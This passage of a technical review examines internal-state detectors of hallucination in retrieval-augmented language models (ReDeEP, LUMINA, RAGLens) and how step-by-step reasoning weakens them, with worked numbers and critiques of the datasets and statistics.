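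*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether reasoning helps a model notice that a text is unreliable, using Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku and a Qwen model with thinking on and off. All four trusted a source more when it described a plausible-sounding method than when it gave little detail. They also trusted a source with specious numbers about as much as one with sound numbers, and thinking did not correct this in any of them. In Qwen, thinking reduced trust in the sources with little detail but not in the plausible-sounding ones.

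## How hallucinated and grounded explanations differ in the hidden states

Islam and colleagues found that hallucinated responses have slightly larger memory shares than grounded ones, by 0.03 on average, but they did not test whether this difference can identify individual hallucinated responses. Other detectors that use a model's internal numbers identify them with moderate to good accuracy. It is less clear that these detectors work by measuring recall, because many hallucinations come from misusing the text rather than adding memorised facts to it.

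### Two collections of marked responses

Comparing hallucinated and grounded responses requires examples in which people have marked anything the supplied text doesn't support. Islam and colleagues used two collections of such examples. The larger, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has 17,790 responses, one from each of six models to each of 2,965 prompts. The task is to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages in 989 prompts, to describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews in 1,033, and to summarise a news story in 943.

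Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review settled considerable differences. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. 43.1% of responses had at least one marked passage. Annotators also recorded whether each marked passage contradicted the text or added baseless information, and whether the problem was evident or subtle.

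The smaller collection is Dolly (AC), where AC stands for "accurate context". *RefChecker* (2024) built it from 100 prompts in a public set of instructions, covering summarization, questions about a passage, and extracting information from a text. Islam and colleagues report that it has 297 examples, which is three times 99, so it probably contains responses from three models to almost all of the prompts.

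Few of these responses explain the reasons for an answer. Most are summaries, descriptions of businesses or practical advice, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound. A difference between hallucinated and grounded responses in these collections may therefore not hold for an explanation like the one about the cafe.

### Which model wrote the labelled responses?

Islam and colleagues report that they found labels only for Llama-3.1-8B, their main model. But the responses that Niu and colleagues collected for RAGTruth came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) later added labelled responses from Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding one response for each of RAGTruth's 450 test prompts brings the total to 18,240, the size that Islam and colleagues give.

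*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) tested several detectors on the Llama-3-8B responses. One detector caught every hallucinated response, and 54% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. A detector that flagged all 450 responses would get the same result if 243 were hallucinated. Islam and colleagues report that same count, 243 out of 450, for Llama-3.1-8B before they steer it. Together with the earlier evidence, this match makes it almost certain that the labels belong to the older model, Llama-3-8B.

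This matters because the same prompt can lead one model to hallucinate and another not to, as Islam and colleagues point out. If they fed the older model's responses through Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states show how it processes text that another model wrote. If Llama-3.1-8B wrote new responses instead, the labels may not fit them.

### A difference of 0.03

For RAGTruth, Islam and colleagues report these averages:

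| Measure | Hallucinated responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Memory projection | 2.2277 | 2.0927 |
| Context projection | 1.8559 | 1.9399 |
| Memory share | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Context share | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The memory projection is about 6% larger in the hallucinated responses, and the context projection is about 4% smaller. According to the paper's abstract, hallucinated responses show "strong alignment" with the memory direction, while context-faithful ones are more balanced. The difference is in the direction described but smaller than the description suggests, since both groups lean towards memory and their memory shares differ by only 0.03. In an earlier check, when Islam and colleagues removed all the supplied text, the memory share rose by 0.28.

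The paper also says that the gap between memory and context is "much higher" in hallucinated responses. It is four times as large (0.08 versus 0.02), but still small in absolute terms.

Whether a difference of 0.03 is useful depends on how much the shares vary within each group, which Islam and colleagues do not report. A common way to measure separation is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen grounded one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the shares in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a difference of 0.03 gives these values:

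| Standard deviation of the memory share | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 |

In the last case, the memory share would be little help in telling whether any single response is hallucinated. With 243 hallucinated and 207 other responses, the difference in averages would still be highly significant (p of about 0.002). A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be too small to sort individual responses.

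The average could also understate a real effect, because a hallucinated response usually contains only a few unsupported words among many grounded ones. Suppose the memory share is 0.51 for grounded tokens and 0.81 for unsupported ones. If a tenth of the tokens are unsupported, the response averages 0.54, the same as in the experiment. Researchers could use Niu and colleagues' markings to compare unsupported and supported words within the same response, at least for the original six models. Sun, Zang and colleagues describe only whole-response labels for the responses they added.

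Comparing words within a response would also remove two other possible causes of the difference, one of which is the task. In the original RAGTruth responses, descriptions of businesses make up 56% of the hallucinated responses but 19% of the others, because models handled the structured data badly. If describing a business produces a larger memory share even when every statement is correct, the hallucinated group will have a larger average for that reason alone.

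Response length could also explain a link between memory share and hallucination. Niu and colleagues found more hallucinations in longer responses and, for questions and summaries, more towards the end. Llama's explanations also shift from the text towards memory after their opening. A long response has more of these later tokens, so it could have both a larger memory share and more hallucinations without one causing the other.

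### How ReDeEP scores a response

ReDeEP detects hallucinations by scoring a model's use of the text and its use of memory separately, then combining the scores. Like Islam and colleagues' method, it is based on the idea that hallucinated responses draw too little on the text and too much on memory. But it measures different parts of the model and needs no learned directions.

Each layer changes a token's hidden state in two steps. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each token on its own. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of what a model has memorised, while some attention heads, called *copying heads*, mainly copy words from earlier in the prompt.

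The *external context score* is meant to capture use of the text. For a given head and response token, Sun, Zang and colleagues take the 10% of tokens in the supplied text that receive the most attention. They average the final-layer hidden states of these tokens to get a list of numbers *e*, and compare it with the final-layer hidden state *x* of the response token:

external context score = (*e* · *x*) / (length of *e* × length of *x*)

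This is the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong part of the text, or that it attended to the right part but the model then wrote something else.

The *parametric knowledge score* is meant to capture use of memory. It measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. To read a prediction in the middle of the model, the researchers use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state. This gives a probability for every possible next token just before the network, *b*, and just after it, *a*. With *m* as the average of the two:

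parametric knowledge score = ½ KL(*b*, *m*) + ½ KL(*a*, *m*)

KL(*b*, *m*) is the sum, over all tokens, of *b* × log(*b*/*m*). The whole expression is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero if the network changes nothing and grows as the two predictions differ more.

Suppose the model is completing a sentence about Max Planck's Nobel Prize, and the only possible words are "Physics" and "Literature". Each has a probability of 0.5 before the feed-forward network. Afterwards, "Physics" has 0.9 and "Literature" 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the score is about 0.15. The score would be the same if the network had instead given 0.9 to "Literature", the false answer in the supplied text, and 0.1 to "Physics". It measures how strongly the network changed the prediction, but not whether the change was towards the remembered answer.

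For each token, ReDeEP adds up the parametric knowledge scores of selected feed-forward networks and subtracts the external context scores of selected heads:

token score = *α* × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − *β* × (sum of external context scores)

The hallucination score of a response is the average of its token scores. A second version works with short stretches of text, called chunks. It uses attention to match each chunk of the response with a chunk of the supplied text, and a separate model to measure how similar their meanings are. This version is faster, but its external context score no longer comes purely from the language model's own states.

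The selected parts and weights vary a lot. For the chunk version on RAGTruth, the researchers chose 3 heads, 4 feed-forward networks and a *β* of 0.6 for Llama-2-7B, but 9 heads, 3 feed-forward networks and a *β* of 1.8 for Llama-2-13B. The token version for Llama-3-8B uses 30 of the 32 feed-forward networks, although the paper attributes excess memory to the later layers. The settings come from labelled examples, so a new model or kind of text may need new labels.

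### Which of the two scores does the work?

Sun, Zang and colleagues first examined Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth. Of its 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average external context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward networks changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses. These are again differences in averages, but the researchers went on to test how well the combined score separates single responses:

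| Collection and model | Best earlier method, AUC | ReDeEP by token, AUC | ReDeEP by chunk, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-2-7B | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.795 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.842 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-3-8B | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.735 |

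The better version of ReDeEP beat the best earlier method in every comparison, though by less than two points for both Llama 2 models on RAGTruth. The larger gains on Dolly (AC) are uncertain because the dataset has only about 100 responses per model.

A detector with an AUC of about 0.75 still makes many mistakes. When Yeh and colleagues reran ReDeEP on the 450 Llama-3-8B responses, they set the threshold to maximise F1, which combines the share of hallucinated responses a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. ReDeEP caught 192 of the 243 hallucinated responses but also flagged 98 of the 207 others. Its F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.70 for flagging every response.

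The researchers also tested each score alone. For the token version on RAGTruth, the AUCs were:

| Model | Parametric knowledge score | External context score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

The external context score was better than the parametric knowledge score for all three models, and adding the parametric knowledge score raised the AUC by only one to two points. The external context score was also better in the chunk version on RAGTruth, although combining the scores helped more there. Results on Dolly (AC) were mixed, and the parametric knowledge score was better for Llama-3-8B.

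As Islam and colleagues note, ReDeEP supports their finding that hallucination goes with a stronger pull towards memory. But on the dataset for which they report averages, weak use of the text predicted hallucination better than the pull towards memory did. Calculating the AUC of the memory projection, the context projection and the memory share on the same 450 responses would show whether their two directions follow the same pattern.

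### Two newer detectors

*LUMINA* also combines a score for the model's use of the text with a score for its use of memory, but doesn't choose particular heads and layers. To measure use of the text, Yeh and colleagues run the model on the response twice, once with the real document and once with an unrelated one. If the predicted next tokens change a lot, the response must depend on the document. This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "using the text" than similarity between hidden states is. It also accounts for meaning, so a shift between two similar words counts for less than one between unrelated words.

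To measure reliance on memory, they apply the logit lens at every layer and record how late the final prediction emerges. A late prediction gets a high score, on the assumption that the layers have been adding stored knowledge. This assumption is doubtful because, in experiments by Minder and colleagues, the answer given in the text came from later layers than the remembered answer. An answer copied from the text could therefore also emerge late.

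Unlike Sun, Zang and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues tested whether their scores change as they should. The text score was higher with documents than without them, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The memory score was higher without documents, and higher for descriptions of businesses than for summaries. All four differences were highly significant in all four models tested.

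However, they treat a larger test statistic as a sign that the two sets of scores are easier to tell apart. This is wrong because the statistic also grows with the number of tokens, and they used more than 65,000. For Mistral-7B, the statistic for summaries against answers was 6.21. If 65,000 tokens were split equally between the two groups, that would correspond to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the two sets of scores would overlap almost completely. The comparison with and without documents gave much larger statistics, from 73 to 94, and is better evidence.

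*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that does not define in advance what counts as using the text or using memory. It starts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at any one token. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

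RAGLens records the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the response, because an average could hide a few unsupported words. It then keeps the features that carry the most information about the human labels, and learns a curve for each one that converts its value into a higher or lower risk of hallucination. It adds these contributions to make its prediction.

On the RAGTruth responses of the two Llama 2 models, the three detectors had these AUCs:

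| Detector | Use of labelled examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP by chunk | To choose heads, layers and weights | 0.746 | 0.824 |
| LUMINA | None | 0.765 | 0.857 |
| RAGLens | To choose features and learn their effects | 0.841 | 0.896 |

With 450 responses, an AUC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.045, so LUMINA's lead over ReDeEP on the smaller model could be due to chance. On Llama-3-8B's responses, both scored about 0.75. RAGLens's lead is more convincing, although RAGLens has the advantage of learning from labels.

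LUMINA did far better than ReDeEP on another dataset, HalluRAG, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 against 0.68 to 0.79. But the precision and recall figures imply that the test included only 79 responses per model, of which 10 to 20 were hallucinated. On two of the three models, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty also had an AUC above 0.9.

Learning from labels has a cost when the task changes. The table shows the AUC of RAGLens, with Llama-2-7B, when it learned from one RAGTruth task and was tested on another:

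| Learned from | Tested on summaries | Tested on questions | Tested on business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Questions | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Business descriptions | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

A detector trained on business descriptions was barely better than guessing on summaries. It should have transferred better if all hallucinations shared one internal sign, such as relying too much on memory. Summaries and questions have more of the signal in common, so it isn't entirely specific to each task. Cutting the number of features from 1,024 to one also lowered accuracy, gradually at first, which suggests that the useful information is spread over more than one or two directions.

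### Recall, recognition or uncertainty

An internal signal can predict hallucination without reflecting what caused it. Yeh and colleagues ran LUMINA on one model to judge responses that another had written. Llama-2-7B judged Llama-3-8B's responses about as well as Llama-3-8B itself did, or better, and it gave stable results on responses from other models, including GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues also applied RAGLens successfully to other models' responses.

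When a model only reads a response, its hidden states cannot show which memories another model used to write it, but they can reflect that a statement doesn't match the document. A detector can use this signal, although it doesn't explain where the hallucination came from. If Llama-3.1-8B was reading the older model's responses, the same signal could also explain the 0.03 difference in memory share.

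The features in RAGLens also fit this explanation. One feature of Llama-3.1-8B becomes active at specific numbers and times that the text doesn't support, such as "at the age of 34" when the text gives no age. Another becomes active at important words that do come from the text, and it lowers the predicted risk of hallucination. Xiong and colleagues found that changing the supplied passages changes the activity of such features, so they don't just respond to numbers in general. But a feature that marks an unsupported age doesn't show whether the model recalled the age from training or made it up.

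Asking a model directly whether a response is hallucinated is much less effective than using its hidden states. When Xiong and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7B to judge RAGTruth responses step by step, its AUC was 0.48, about the same as guessing. RAGLens reached 0.88 with the same model's hidden states. Fine-tuning can close much of the gap without access to hidden states. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to mark hallucinations from the source text and the response alone, and it reached an F1 of 79%, compared with 63% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. Both Llama 2 models are old and small, and newer ones may be much better judges when prompted.

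The memory scores may also work because they track uncertainty. A model that is unsure of the next token may change its prediction more in the later layers, which raises both ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score and LUMINA's memory score. Entropy alone, a much simpler measure, did nearly as well as ReDeEP in tests by Yeh and colleagues. It had an AUC of 0.77 for Llama-2-13B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B, while their rerun of ReDeEP on the same responses had 0.81 and 0.76.

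Entropy does worse in the original ReDeEP results, with an AUC of 0.59 for Llama-2-13B. But the figures for entropy and two other uncertainty measures are identical to four decimal places for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Two models with different responses would almost never produce identical figures, so the researchers probably reused the 7B results for the 13B model.

Sun, Zang and colleagues also compared hallucinated responses with truthful ones that Llama-2-7B could have given without any document. The parametric knowledge score was lower for the truthful responses. If it measured the recall of facts, it might be high for them, because the model knew the answers. The researchers conclude that the model relied on the text in these cases. Another explanation is that the text and the model's memory supported the same answer, so the later layers had little left to change. Comparing hallucinated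 and grounded responses with the same entropy would help to separate recall from uncertainty.

### Hallucination without excess recall

Some hallucinations contain nothing that the model needed to remember. The examples below come from Niu and colleagues. The likely causes are interpretations, since the annotators recorded types of error and not their causes:

| Supplied text | Response | Likely cause |
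|---|---|---|
| 3D ultrasounds work best at 20 to 32 weeks, and the best pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks. | Schedule the scan at 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. | Mixing two facts from the text |
| It is hard to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. | Misreading |
| A couple divorced in 1968, and she next met the surviving members of the band at a premiere in 2006. | The couple later reconciled and attended the premiere. | Faulty inference |
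| The happy hour is amazing. | The happy hour is daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. | Recall of typical hours, or invention |

Every number in the ultrasound response comes from the text, so a detector that looks only for excess reliance on memory could easily miss the hallucination. The context share might even be high, because the model is copying. The same could happen when a model combines facts from two of the three passages that come with a question, such as by giving one medicine's dosage for another. RAGTruth has no separate category for this kind of error, so its frequency is unknown.

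Some fields in the business data had the value "null", meaning that the information was missing. Models often treated this as "no" and wrote, for example, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. These errors account for 11.5% of all marked passages and 59% of GPT-4's marked passages in business descriptions. They come from misinterpreting the prompt and have little to do with recall.

ReDeEP's attention measurements suggest that the model often attends to the right part of the text and still gets it wrong. In hallucinated responses by Llama-2-7B, GPT-4o judged the stretch of text that received the most attention to be relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases. Sun, Zang and colleagues infer that the model usually loses information after attending to it. Stored knowledge might overwrite that information, or the model might combine it wrongly or fail to copy it.

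They tested causes more directly by interfering with the model as it processed truthful responses. Replacing the attention of copying heads with noise lowered the probability of those responses more than doing the same to other heads. Multiplying the output of the selected feed-forward networks by ten also did more damage than multiplying that of neighbouring ones. These results show that the selected parts matter for producing grounded text, but not that they fail in the same way when a model hallucinates on its own, since a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation.

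Islam and colleagues accept that their memory direction is "neither a unique nor a complete causal mechanism for hallucination". Researchers could use RAGTruth to test how much hallucination it explains, by calculating the memory share separately for passages that contradict the text, passages caused by missing data and passages that add outside information. If excess recall is the main cause only of the additions, their memory share should be clearly higher than that of the other two types. If all three have the same share, the direction probably tracks something more general, such as uncertainty.

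Niu and colleagues count added information as hallucinated even when it may be true, because applications of this kind usually require the model to stay within the documents. They flag these cases separately, which make up 13.5% of marked passages overall and 29% of those in answers to questions.

Yeh and colleagues found the opposite case when they had GPT-5 classify 50 responses that LUMINA had flagged as hallucinated but annotators had not. In 24% of them, the retrieved documents were irrelevant or too vague to answer the question, so the model either declined to answer or drew on its own knowledge. In another 32%, GPT-5 judged the annotators' label to be wrong.

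GPT-5 attributed 64% of a set of 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA missed to mostly grounded summaries with an isolated error. These summaries drew so heavily on the text that LUMINA didn't detect the few words that departed from it. The memory share of a whole response is therefore a poor guide to whether each statement has support, at least for summaries and probably for long explanations too.

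## Whether the internal signs survive step-by-step reasoning

Detectors that rely on a model's confidence in its answer often get worse when the model reasons first. Detectors that compare several answers, or that learn from labelled hidden states, are less affected. Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether answers are correct, not whether a supplied text supports them. Islam and colleagues did not test whether their memory and context shares still separate hallucinated from grounded responses after a step-by-step prompt.

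### Fewer wrong answers, weaker warnings

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, first gave models multiple-choice questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. They treated every wrong answer as a hallucination and measured how well the probabilities of the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones:

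| Model | Question set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps | AUC, direct | AUC, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
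| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

In every row, the model made fewer mistakes and the remaining ones were harder to detect. The first row could be due to chance, because Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 ARC questions wrong after reasoning. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation there.

The main experiment used free-form answers from four models, three versions of the step-by-step prompt and eight detectors. Three of the datasets contain factual questions, and the fourth asks for summaries of news stories. The researchers graded each response in two ways, by matching its words to a reference answer and by comparing its meaning. Adding up their results for each detector gives these totals:

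| Detector | What it measures | Settings in which the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | The confidence the model states when asked | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Whether the model judges that other sampled answers support this one | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the model's internal activity is on particular earlier tokens | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 64 of 96 (67%) |
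| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between sampled answers | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| LLM-Check, hidden score | How varied the hidden states are within one response | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | How varied the hidden states are across sampled answers | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| LLM-Check, attention score | How the model distributes its attention | 41 of 96 (43%) |

Cheng, Su and colleagues report that step-by-step prompts worsened detection in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. Their tables have no Verbalized Certainty results for the DeepSeek model or the summaries, so the correct total is probably 726 settings, which would make the share 61%. By either count, detection stayed the same or improved in a large minority of settings.

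They conclude that detectors based on internal states degrade more than those that compare answers. The totals support this for perplexity and Sharpness, but these two gave almost identical results, so they barely count as separate evidence. The two LLM-Check scores, which use hidden states and attention more directly, did about as well as the detectors that compare answers. The totals also count a fall of 0.001 the same as a fall of 0.1.

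How much the prompts reduced errors depends heavily on how the answers were graded. On the HaluEval questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 37% when graded by wording, but from 40% to 77% when graded by meaning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the DeepSeek model's share of truthful answers fell from 56% to 21% with the prompts.

Only the news summary task supplied a text. The AUC fell in 109 of its 168 settings (65%), but most detectors had started between 0.5 and 0.7, so they had little accuracy to lose. The grading compared each summary with a reference summary, so a summary that accurately reported a different part of the story would get a low grade. Even this task therefore does not measure whether the text supports the summary.

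### Why a wrong answer can look certain

In one of the study's examples, the question is when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The correct answer is early January, but the model answered "during the summer" both with and without reasoning. The detector gave the direct answer a high hallucination score and the one with reasoning only an average score.

When a model answers directly, the probability of its answer can reflect its uncertainty between the options. If it reasons first, it reaches a conclusion before giving its final answer. The final answer just repeats that conclusion, so its probability is high whether or not it is right, and mostly measures whether the answer matches the reasoning.

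Suppose that 60% of the chains of reasoning a model might write about the Earth end in "summer" and 40% end in "January". After each chain, the model gives the chain's own conclusion a probability of 0.98 and the other answer 0.02. The overall probability of "summer" is then:

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.596

A detector given the probability 0.596 could issue a warning. But a detector that uses only one response gets 0.98, because the model has already written one particular chain. The model was uncertain about which chain to write, and the answer's probability no longer reflects that. Sampling ten chains would reveal this uncertainty, since about four would reach a different answer from the other six.

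*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this *implicit answer conditioning* and provides evidence for it in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches long. It gave this answer with or without reasoning, but when it reasoned, its confidence rose sharply as the reasoning approached the answer. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone does not explain the effect. Hiding parts of the reasoning from the model also gave results consistent with implicit answer conditioning.

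As the calculation predicts, agreement between sampled answers remained a reliable signal in their tests and often improved with reasoning. It fails when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time. When Cheng, Su and colleagues asked for Walter Matthau's first film, the correct title appeared in only 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. The model's stated confidence in its wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after it wrote that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia".

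If a model's uncertainty appears during its reasoning, a detector should measure it there. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this in models that reason about images. Entropy during the reasoning predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.786, while entropy during the final answer did worse than chance. The length of the reasoning alone reached 0.776, so entropy may have added little beyond the fact that models reason for longer about questions that are difficult for them.

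### An invented example with two causes

Detection accuracy could fall even if step-by-step reasoning left the internal signals unchanged. Step-by-step prompts may mainly correct the mistakes that were easy to detect, since working through the question helps most when a model gives two answers similar probabilities. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect on average.

The numbers below are invented. A model answers 100 questions directly and gets 40 wrong, and a detector flags 32 of those errors. In the second row, reasoning corrects 20 of the flagged errors and changes nothing else. In the third, it also makes the model confident about seven of the errors that remain:

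| Case | Wrong answers | Flagged | Missed | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Reasoning corrects 20 flagged errors | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Reasoning also hides 7 errors | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |

With reasoning, in the second and third rows, the model makes half as many mistakes as with direct answers, but the detector catches a smaller share of them. In the second row, the user is still better off, because more answers are right and no more errors get past the detector. In the third row, almost twice as many errors get past it as with direct answers.

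Most of the results above compare all the errors before reasoning with all the errors after it, so they cannot separate these two causes. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the same answers from Qwen3-8B and extracted the hidden states at every layer, once with the reasoning in front of the answer and once without it. Because the answers were identical, correcting easy errors could not explain a change in detection. Results with the reasoning were mixed and sometimes worse, so reasoning text can obscure the signal in hidden states but doesn't always do so.

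### Detectors made for long reasoning

Zhang, Guo and colleagues then built a detector based on how stable an answer is. They slightly disturb the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer begins, and let the model continue. If small disturbances often change the answer, the model's support for it is fragile. They use many such trials to train a small network that transforms the hidden states of answers so that stable and unstable ones are easier to tell apart. On TruthfulQA, this raised the detection score by almost 20 points, to 86.6%.

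Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, instead remove steps that are irrelevant or repeat one another before they apply a detector. They train a small network to recognise such steps from how little attention the final answer pays to them. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-8B on questions that require several steps:

| Detector | Full reasoning | After removing steps |
|---|---|---|
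| Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Direction in hidden states, found without labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on labelled hidden states | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The last row matters because Cheng, Su and colleagues deliberately left out detectors that need training. A trained classifier reached 0.78 on the full reasoning, while perplexity was close to guessing. So the hidden states still contained information about errors, even though the model's confidence in its words had become almost useless for detecting them.

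In a separate test on TruthfulQA, removing about 70% of the steps worked best, while removing steps at random made detection worse. This approach suits a user who only wants to know whether the final answer is right. It could work poorly for checking an explanation, because a step that doesn't affect the answer may still contain an unsupported statement that the reader will believe.

Other methods score the steps themselves. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a classifier on the hidden states of each sentence, giving more weight to its later tokens. Its AUC was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. For Llama, the AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last, which suggests new errors become harder to distinguish as the text gets longer.

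The labels make these results hard to interpret. Claude 4.5 marked each sentence that was "incorrect or unsupported", but a study of grounding has to separate these two properties. The labels also depended partly on whether the final answer was correct, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict that instead.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, track the hidden states from one step to the next and look for the first abrupt departure from the usual path. One version of their detector gave stable results across models and datasets, but it must be given labels for which steps are correct in the reasoning it is scoring. The version that works without these labels did well on material like its training data, but its performance dropped sharply on other models and datasets. Such detectors can also transfer poorly when models answer directly, so step-by-step reasoning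 is not the only cause. In that setting, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that classifiers based on individual neurons had an average AUC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on others.

The most negative result comes from *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling, 2026), which examined whether hidden states show which step ruined an attempt that could otherwise have succeeded. In reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, no single classifier located the step better than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. A classifier trained to predict whether the answer was correct missed 81% of the cases in which one step had made the 8B model's attempt unrecoverable. Lu and colleagues' higher scores do not contradict this, because recognising sentences that look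 wrong is a different task from finding the one that caused the failure. A new detector still needs to be compared with a baseline as simple as length.

### A right answer with unsupported steps

Most of these detectors are trained or evaluated on whether answers or steps are correct, which is a poor substitute for whether a supplied text supports them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) had people check each step in 437 chains of reasoning about supplied passages. A step passed if the passages stated it or if it followed logically from them, and it failed if it used outside knowledge, even if that knowledge was true. Of the chains with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. A detector that perfectly predicted correct answers would therefore pass about half of the chains that contained an unsupported step.

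That share may not apply to ordinary responses, because the researchers chose pieces on which automatic judges had disagreed. But it shows that a piece can often have one property without the other. The annotators' agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, also shows that people can label the support for individual steps consistently.

Unlike RAGTruth, GRACE has a separate category for facts from the passages that the model attached to the wrong person or thing. Researchers could therefore use it to test whether the memory share is lower for these errors than for claims that no passage supports. GRACE includes only labeled text, so they would first have to run each piece of reasoning through the model that wrote it and record the hidden states.

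### The missing test of memory and context shares

Islam and colleagues studied hallucination and step-by-step prompting in separate experiments. The hallucination experiment did not compare the two prompts, and the prompting experiment had no labels for hallucination, so neither can show whether hallucinated step-by-step explanations have a larger memory share than grounded ones.

Together, the two results suggest that a detector that treats a low memory share as a sign of grounding could be unreliable for step-by-step responses. The step-by-step prompt usually lowered the memory projection at the answer token, so the detector could rate every answer as better grounded, including those with unsupported explanations. The average difference between hallucinated and other responses was only 0.03, so even a small shift caused by the prompt could exceed it. A new threshold for step-by-step responses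 would correct a uniform shift, but it would not help if the two groups had moved closer together.

ReDeEP's memory score could have a similar weakness, because the layers it measures may barely change the prediction once the reasoning has determined the answer. This weakness would mainly affect the final answer. When the model first writes an unsupported fact in its explanation, no earlier statement has made that fact easy to predict, so the signal may still be present.

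The closest existing work, *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), trains classifiers on the hidden states of models that reason at length about images and text. At each token, the classifier predicts whether a conflict between two sources of knowledge is affecting the model. Tokens affected by a conflict are very rare in long reasoning, so the training gives them extra weight. The approach shows how to look for these signals during reasoning, but detecting a conflict does not measure how much the model relies on each source, and many unsupported statements involve no conflict.

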